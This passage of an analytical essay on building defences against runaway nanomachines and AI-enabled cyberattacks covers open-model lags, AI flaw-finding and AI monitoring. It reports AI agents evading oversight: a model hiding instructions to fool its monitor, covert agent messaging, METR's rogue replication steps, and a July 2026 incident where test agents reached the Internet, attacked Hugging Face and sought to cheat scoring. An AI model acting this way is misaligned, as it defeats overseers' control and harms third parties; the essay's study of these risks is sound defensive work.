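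**Secrecy** keeps attackers from practising on a copy of the defence, but it becomes less effective over time because each attack reveals something about the defence. It also conflicts with the inspections that would reassure rivals and with the Foresight Institute's plan for shields with open designs. Cryptographers compromise by publishing the method and keeping secret only a key, which they can change if someone steals it. A shield could similarly have a public design, with detectors that each site chose at random and replaced regularly. An attacker could still study the design, but a threat that passed one site's detectors might not pass another's.

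Rapid updates shorten the time an evasion works. If attackers take 30 days to find a new way through, the shield is open half the time when defenders take 30 days to close it, and about 9% of the time when they take three. This assumes that attackers use each discovery at once and start looking again after each fix. A patient attacker would save several and use them together, as the makers of Stuxnet did with four unknown flaws in Windows. Three days is also far too long against anything that spreads as fast as the Slammer worm.

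The last option is to aim at something the threat cannot change without harming itself. Measles mutates about as readily as flu, yet most measles vaccines still descend from a virus that doctors took from a boy in 1954, and two doses protect about 97% of people. The best antibodies attack parts of the measles virus that it needs to enter cells, so mutants that escape the antibodies tend to infect poorly. Researchers are trying something similar for flu by aiming vaccines at the stem of haemagglutinin, which changes much less than the head, but none has reached the market yet.

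A runaway nanomachine also has to take in material and give off heat, however it is disguised. All living things do the same, so these signals stand out only once there are a great many replicators, or when a sensor has a record of normal levels in that place. A shield could use them as a backstop to faster detectors that look for known threats. An attacker who fooled the faster detectors would still have to choose between replicators that multiply quickly and get noticed, and ones that multiply slowly and give people time to respond.

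## Whether a shield can be ready before the threat

Diversity, secrecy and quick updates help only if the shield exists when the first attack comes, and Drexler did not expect it to be ready by then. A shield would be harder to design than a replicator, and it would be made with assemblers, so nobody could build it until dangerous replicators were already possible. He expected a "time of danger" that even vigorous preparation would not prevent.

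### How long the danger could last

Hal Finney's complaint that Freitas's fleet would come too late applies to any shield that needs advanced nanotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky also thought other weapons would come before microscopic ones. He expected fighter jets made of diamond-like materials, then mass launches of nuclear weapons grown in vats, and thought people would have to survive these before facing microscopic weapons.

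Bradbury replied that growing a bomb would still require uranium. He also wanted to start the defence with heat-sensing satellites, but they can't stop anything, and the part of the shield that stops threats would still arrive late.

Suppose that, once the enabling technology arrives, an attacker needs a years to make a working threat, and controls on the technology add another d years. The defender needs s years to build a shield but can do h years of that work in advance. The danger period is then

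s − h − a − d

If the shield takes ten years to build, the threat takes one, and nobody prepares, the danger lasts nine years. Starting work on the shield four years early and delaying the threat by three years would cut the danger to two years. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% in each dangerous year, the total risk would fall from about 17% to 4%.

### Delay and advance design

Drexler thought containment would be easy at first. The leading force could keep replicators behind several walls or in space laboratories, and simple replicators would lack the intelligence to escape. It could also slow imitators by organizing the project so that nobody knew more than a small part of how the first assemblers were made. Bradbury expected other advanced countries to develop the technology within a few years of the first. If he was right, secrecy could delay them by only a few years.

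Designing the shield in simulation, as the Foresight Institute proposes, would also shorten the dangerous period. Attackers can use simulation too, but it saves them less time because they have less work to do. In the example above, if four years of simulation let the attacker have a design ready on the first day, a falls from one year to zero, and the defender still gains three years overall. But neither side can fully test a design in simulation, and the errors it misses matter more for a shield, which must almost never fail.

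In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed a broader strategy called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. Freitas and Merkle favoured a version that distinguishes between groups instead of technologies. Responsible groups would develop defences quickly, while governments hindered "nations of concern".

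Choosing which technologies to speed up works best when defence and attack need different tools. Governments can install air filters without making it easier to engineer a virus, but speeding up assemblers to build Drexler's shield would also bring dangerous replicators closer. Choosing who gets the tools could work even when defence and attack need the same ones, if someone can decide who is responsible and keep the tools from everyone else.

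Governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, this took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Enforcement still depended on the scarcity of enriched uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that restrictions also block useful applications. They want societies to reduce the harm that a given spread of AI would do, alongside efforts to limit that spread.

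### The adaptation buffer

In AI, the time defenders have to prepare can be measured by the gap between the best models and widely available ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this gap an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner argues that trying to keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever would fail, because the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the best models cost more and more to train. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

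She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous abilities, and that researchers could lengthen it by forecasting those abilities earlier. Her examples of how to use the time include training the operators of power grids and water systems, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for DNA. Most of these are passive protection or ordinary preparation and need no active shield.

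The buffer is short because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the closed models that companies run on their own computers. *Open-weight models*, by the research organization Epoch AI, lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

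Hacking ability matters more here than general ability, and open models are somewhat further behind closed ones in it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison between earlier closed models and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is the strongest open model on Epoch's index of hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months, which it calls a "preparation time" for defenders. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months.

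These figures may understate the buffer. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the published questions. The strongest open models are also hard to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and that its recommended setup uses at least 64 specialized chips. A wealthy criminal group could rent those chips, but a teenager probably couldn't afford to.

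The same article covers a Mozilla report that found open models lagging closed ones by 4.4 months. The report also found that the length of task open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation is fragile, and Epoch's figures don't show the gap narrowing.

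Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, shows how quickly an advantage can disappear. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open model came close to Mythos at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break in. GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran the comparison, and one test does not show that the models are equal.

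Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, but a much shorter one, before releasing its model's weights, which could not then be recalled. It announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### What defenders can do with early access

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the partners with early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with the model. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 31 a year earlier. Many of the fixes were for minor problems or long-unused code.

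Mozilla argues that this could give defenders a lasting advantage. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that automated tools missed, since one person could spend months looking for one way in. If a machine can find nearly every flaw an expert can, the defender can search first and fix flaws until it finds no more. This is the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching favours defence. It also reverses Drexler's problem, because the defender gets the decisive tool first and uses it for much the same task as the attacker.

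A software fix protects only the users who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But the changed code is public, and AI can work backwards from it to the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built eight working exploits on its own.

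Epoch AI then tried this with GLM-5.3, using fixes that were already in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. The model built a working attack on all six Firefox releases tested, for about $1,000 each. A malicious page could have used these attacks to read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news article about the test. All six escaped the browser's protective sandbox through the same previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about $100,000, so the result depends heavily on the target.

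Browsers usually update themselves, but many organizations install fixes by hand. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to have used, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Attackers typically began scanning the Internet for such a flaw within five days. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier.

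If finding and fixing flaws took two months of a four-month buffer, organizations would have two months left to install the fixes. At the speed Verizon measured, nearly half the flaws would still be open when the buffer ended. AI could shorten the first two months by writing fixes, but a hospital would still have to check that an update didn't stop its scanners from working. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI said that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. But the same article reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents.

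Researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that security teams were under strain, but thinks this looks like the system working, as more people join the effort to repair the Internet. Disclosures could surge because defenders are finding more flaws, because attackers are, or both. The number of successful attacks would be better evidence of who is winning.

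A few months is long enough for a company with automatic updates to repair its software, but much too short to develop Drexler's shield, or to make a vaccine at the speed of the first COVID-19 vaccines. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would succeed if AI advanced so fast that several new dangers arrived at once.

### Who pays

A shield that protected everyone would be a public good, because one person's protection would not reduce anyone else's and nobody could exclude people who hadn't paid. Suppose a shield costs $10 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of 100 countries. Together they would gain ten times what they spent, but no country would build it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

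Free software has the same problem. OpenSSL, an encryption program that much of the web relied on, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014. A dozen technology companies, which could easily have afforded to help earlier, then promised at least $100,000 a year each for three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

The economist Scott Barrett, in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, sorted public goods by whose effort determines the result. Some depend on the single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, so a rich country may pay for it alone. Others depend on total effort, as cutting greenhouse gas emissions does. A third kind depends on the weakest link, so one country's failure can undo everyone else's work.

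Different parts of a shield would depend on the best single effort, the total effort or the weakest link. Design depends mostly on the best single effort, which makes it easier to fund and favours the leading power. Cleaning indoor air depends largely on total effort, since each building that installs filters slows an outbreak a little. Containment is closer to a weakest-link problem. If 195 countries each had a 99% chance of stopping a replicator from escaping their territory, and their failures were independent, the chance of all succeeding would be only about 14%. Raising each country's chance to 99.9% would raise that figure to about 82%. A rich country already at 99.9% would therefore gain more by helping a weaker one than by improving its own defences.

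The eradication of smallpox shows that countries can pay for a weakest-link defence. Every country had to eliminate the disease, or the rest would have had to keep vaccinating. In 1966 the WHO's member states approved the budget for an intensified campaign by only two votes. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million. International donors paid roughly a third, and the affected countries paid the rest.

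The United States had been free of smallpox since 1949, but protecting itself still cost about $150 million in 1968, half as much as the entire eradication campaign. It stopped routine childhood vaccination against smallpox in 1972. Helping poorer countries eliminate the disease was therefore a good investment on financial grounds alone. Runaway nanomachines cost governments nothing today, so a shield against them offers no such saving.

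## AI as the shield's sensor and responder

AI could make parts of a shield much cheaper by doing work that now takes large teams of experts. As the sensor, it would have to recognize threats that nobody had seen before. It would also have to judge within seconds whether to act, since people cannot react fast enough to a threat like the Slammer worm. As the responder, it would then have to design a countermeasure, such as a software fix or an antibody, while the threat was still spreading.

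### The case for a digital immune system

Ali Nouri, a former president of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote *To defend against malicious AI* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nouri (2025) argued that the United States was relying too much on denying rivals the best chips and asking companies to build safeguards into their models. He wrote that China was making up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them together, and that nobody could enforce safeguards on models that anyone can download.

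He wanted to add "defensive AI", specialized models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and contain threats before people notice them. Banks already use such models to detect fraudulent payments within milliseconds. A model trained on a power grid's normal readings might detect unusual voltage changes before they damaged equipment. Another model, in a laboratory that makes DNA to order, would check each request against a constantly updated collection of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a match. He wanted the government to fund these models, test them, help small utilities and schools install them, and protect them from tampering.

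Nouri's examples are not equally hard. Banks see fraud every day, so their models can learn from many attacks, and customers whose payments are wrongly blocked can usually try again. A grid operator may never have seen a serious attack, so its model can learn only what is normal and may also flag a storm or a new power station. Comparing DNA with known fragments works mainly against relatives of known germs. Nouri also admitted that tools for detecting AI-generated disinformation were not keeping up.

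Splitting Infinity's blog post *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* predicts that language models and mathematical proofs of correctness will make hacking prohibitively hard. Such strong defense is more plausible for software than for most other things a shield might protect, because defenders can rewrite software.

### A contest without human help

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much of this work AI could do alone. Its AI Cyber Challenge began with 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each built a system to search real open-source programs for flaws, prove each flaw existed by triggering it, and write a fix. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most of them new but inspired by old ones, so that the AI models could not have seen the answers in training.

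Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, each with $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credit. A fix earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Both earned fewer points the longer the system took, and a high rate of wrong submissions reduced the score.

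The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, or 68% of all those planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and fixed 25%. A fix took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found real, unplanted flaws, of which DARPA counted 18 and Zhang and colleagues counted 25.

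DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be a single step, such as proving that a flaw exists. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one system fixed. One good system working alone would have cost less, since the seven systems often worked on the same flaws.

The results were weaker in ways that matter for a shield. Several systems broke down, including those in second and third place, which stopped working partway through. The winner gained most of its lead after those two stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

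The other weakness was that many fixes were wrong. Among the six teams that submitted more than a few, the share of correct fixes ranged from 23% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler AI programs a proof of each flaw and asked for a fix. Of the fixes that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% from one program and 46% from the other. Some of the rejected fixes hid the crash without removing its cause, one produced images with the wrong colours at the edges, and another introduced a memory leak. Both programs used a model from February 2025, so current models probably do better. But a shield that relied on automatic tests of its countermeasures could still install a bad one everywhere, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty update.

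DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, may have come closer to stopping an actual attack. Google said in July 2025 that its analysts had found signs of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not identify it. Big Sleep found the flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones, and the developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. By Google's account, human analysts supplied the first clue, so the AI did only part of the sensor's job.

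### What early access has achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it let customers scan code with the newer Mythos 5 and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

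OpenAI took a similar approach. It offered a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It later gave security professionals a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

Anthropic publishes a running record of the flaws it finds in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compares successive versions of that record.

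| Anthropic's record | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | about 1,700 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000, and the number marked as fixed grew by 15. Security expert Bruce Schneier had already written in June that something about the data seemed "fishy", because Anthropic claimed so many flaws, showed so few fixes and would not release details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

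The record probably undercounts the fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed, and developers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The record also leaves out fixes Glasswing's partners made to their own software. But maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of these reports are older than that, so this delay can't explain all of the gap.

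The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that 94.2% of the findings its outside reviewers checked were real, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers decided not to fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, looked at 34 of the 45 reports he received, rejected 19 and rated six as minor. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, so its figure for reviewed findings is a poor guide to the quality of what some maintainers receive.

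### Attackers' progress and the new bottleneck

Over the same months, AISI measured how quickly models were improving at attack. It tracked their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year rather than about 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than even the faster trend predicted, though AISI could not say whether the trend had changed.

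Defenders may gain at least as much from this as attackers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI suggested hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning and coding. The same progress helps people who repair software. A time horizon also measures what a model can do in a test, not how many real attacks succeed.

Anthropic says that security work is now slowed by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than by finding them. By 8 October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. The number found grew by roughly 215 a day that autumn. If an expert needed half a working day to check each one, keeping up would take more than 100 experts working every day of the week. Some volunteer maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

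Companies that own their code have less trouble fixing it. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used one of its models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own programs, compared with 15 recorded fixes in eight weeks for open-source software. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued nearly 1,100 security fixes in November, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025. For Microsoft's products, the bottleneck is therefore more likely to be the customers, who have to test and install the fixes.

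Attackers can move faster than that. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google and its security firm Mandiant found that at least one group of attackers no longer needs a person to turn a newly released fix into a working attack. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has started letting some customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers finish reviewing them. Given how many AI-written fixes in the DARPA study passed automatic checks but were wrong, those customers are accepting a greater risk of breaking their systems in exchange for less time exposed to attack.

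### How AI could make a shield more dangerous

Futurium's *Weaponized at Birth*, an opinion piece, argues that a human supervisor offers no protection if the machine acts before the supervisor can understand what is happening. Its author is promoting a product and gives no evidence, but a DARPA contest provides some support. The two finalists with the least accurate fixes submitted many of their wrong ones in bursts, on one or two programs. They lost points for this, but on a live network a burst of bad fixes could shut down a hospital before anyone noticed. The AI may also do things nobody asked for. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

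One reply is to let other machines interrupt an automated shield. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. An automatic rule then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. A similar rule could pause a shield that suddenly acted far more often than usual. The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm would have less than doubled during a five-second pause. But a real attack also makes a shield act more often, so an attacker might trigger the pause on purpose.

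Sensors that run the same model are likely to miss the same attacks, and using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

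All seven finalists missed the same nine of DARPA's planted flaws. Two involved scrambled data that language models kept getting wrong. The best response is to combine AI with detectors that work differently. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and the AI systems found 22 that it could not. For a shield, this suggests keeping older kinds of detector running alongside the AI, even after the AI outperforms them.

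**Overly lenient monitors.** An AI that monitors another AI could be too lenient, even unintentionally. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A hostile AI can also manipulate its monitor. Mikhail Terekhov and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model that knew how its monitor worked could hide instructions in its output that led the monitor to approve harmful work.

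Every AI sensor has a version of this problem, because it has to read material an enemy may have written. Training does not reliably solve it. Help Net Security reports that researchers retrained AI agents on a larger collection of such hidden instructions, and the agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests.

Deliberate collusion is harder to study. The experiment in which one AI warned another by writing about the weather shows that models can pass messages people don't notice, but not that they would do so against their owners' wishes in a working shield. Defenders can use an older, weaker model as the monitor, since it is less capable of plotting, though it will also miss more. They can also test the monitor by planting fake violations. If it catches all of 300 fakes, its owner can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. This works only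 if the monitor can't tell the fakes from real violations, and it gives little evidence about kinds of violations nobody thought to plant.

Defenders who depend on a few companies' AI models can lose access to them overnight. Anthropic announced in 2026 that the US government had suspended all access to two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export control directive. Mythos 5 was available for scanning code by 21 August, but a hospital abroad that relied on it would have had no say in the suspension. Under the August arrangement, most defenders receive the model's findings but cannot use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This keeps the model away from attackers but makes it harder for defenders to check how it works or adapt it.

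Cost also limits who can take part. A researcher at Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 scanning a large program with Claude and learn little. DARPA's finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use, and these are much cheaper to run. But most of them were built around commercial models, so they only partly reduce defenders' dependence on the companies that provide those models. Two teams adapted open models, and only one used them in the final. A defender who wants full control can run an open-weight model instead, but will be months behind anyone with access to the best closed one.

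### What would show which side AI favours

Rescanning the same program with each new model would be a better test of whether AI favours defenders than the number of flaws found, which can't settle the question. If AI does favour them, each scan should find fewer serious flaws than the last, as Mozilla expects. If stronger models keep finding as many, defenders are not catching up.

Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, and version 160, released in November, fixed almost 100. The drop fits Mozilla's prediction, but it is only a hint, because the two figures don't count quite the same thing and Firefox, a single program maintained by a rich organization, isn't typical.

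The number of flaws that attackers use matters more. Hackaday reports that by mid-November, about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 had appeared on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. These low figures are encouraging, but attackers have always used only a small fraction of known flaws, and successful attacks can go unnoticed for a long time. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix appeared.

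The most convincing evidence on whether AI favours defenders would come from comparing break-ins at organizations that had early access to the strongest models with break-ins at similar organizations that did not. If the first group had fewer break-ins, and the gap lasted after attackers got equally good models, AI would have favoured defenders. If the gap closed as soon as attackers caught up, early access would have given defenders only a temporary advantage. If break-ins rose in both groups while companies were fixing more flaws than ever, attackers would be gaining more from AI than defenders.

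## Shields against runaway AI systems

The attackers in those break-ins are people using AI. An AI that attacked without anyone directing it would be harder to stop, because there would be nobody to arrest and perhaps no owner able to switch it off. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the term "rogue replication" for the worst version of this, in which an AI agent gets hold of computing power, runs copies of itself there and resists attempts to shut it down.

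### How a rogue AI would spread

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, describes the steps by which AI agents could replicate outside human control. Someone would steal or publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or the model would copy them out itself. The copies would then earn or steal money, buy or rent chips, and spread across many hidden sites so that police could not close them all. The paper estimates that capturing 5% of the market for one type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It finds no decisive barrier to a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The analysis was theoretical and assumed agents much more capable than those of 2024.

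An AI that pays for its own computers would grow like any other replicator. Suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $60, and setting up another copy costs $500. Each copy would take 50 days to save $500, so the population would double about every 35 days, and defenders could hold it steady by shutting down 2% of the copies each day. If the copies earned less than $50 a day, they would die out even if nobody found them. But if each copy could break into one suitable computer a day, the population would double daily, and defenders would have to shut down half the copies every day to hold it steady. Preventing fraud and securing servers would therefore slow a rogue AI before anyone detected it.

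The size of AI models also slows their spread. The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long, while the strongest open-weight models take up more than a terabyte and run on dozens of specialized chips. Copying 1.5 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than three hours. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabit per second, the same copy would take about four and a half months. Such limits are a passive protection, but they don't stop the spread of models whose weights anyone can already download.

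### How close current systems are

In April 2025 AISI, the British institute that measured the models' hacking skills, published a set of self-replication tests called RepliBench. The tests cover 20 kinds of task, such as obtaining weights, renting computers and staying in place after someone tries to remove the agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20, and on nine in their hardest versions. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. Models were good at renting computers and writing programs that spread, and poor at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

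In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, though it thought the models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A year earlier, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made the more alarming claim that two open models started working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the files and tools, which left out most of the hard steps.

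METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies monitored them. It judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, and it expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could withdraw silently and remove details, and METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not think important. The risk may therefore have been somewhat higher than the published account suggests.

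### The July 2026 incident

Four months later, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had unintentionally included tasks that nobody could complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

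The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. They found a way to leave one another messages, reached the Internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table, based mostly on OpenAI's technical report, shows who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the Internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important this was |
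| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had made a shared service crash | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked some routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected intruders in its main systems | It cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
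| 19 July | An alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies found the same stolen credentials in their investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public a day later |

On 20 July, OpenAI staff closed 311 file stores that the agents used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI finished shutting down the research model's family on 29 July.

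METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board that started on 8 July. More than 50 joined within a few hours. By 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents appear to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI's software scored the test, so that they could cheat on the impossible tasks. The attack could not have raised their scores, because the scoring software did not include the check they were trying to get around.

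The agents worked fast. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of their actions over five days, including 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the attack "largely with AI of our own". According to the blogger Dubach, it cut the agents off about two days after they entered its main systems.

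OpenAI was much slower. It connected its agents to the attack 12 days after they regained Internet access and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the forbidden messages. The alert that started its investigation was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own network, and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the others out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's detectors raised alarms in June and early July, but people judged each one to be a technical fault or a local problem, and faster detectors would not have changed that.

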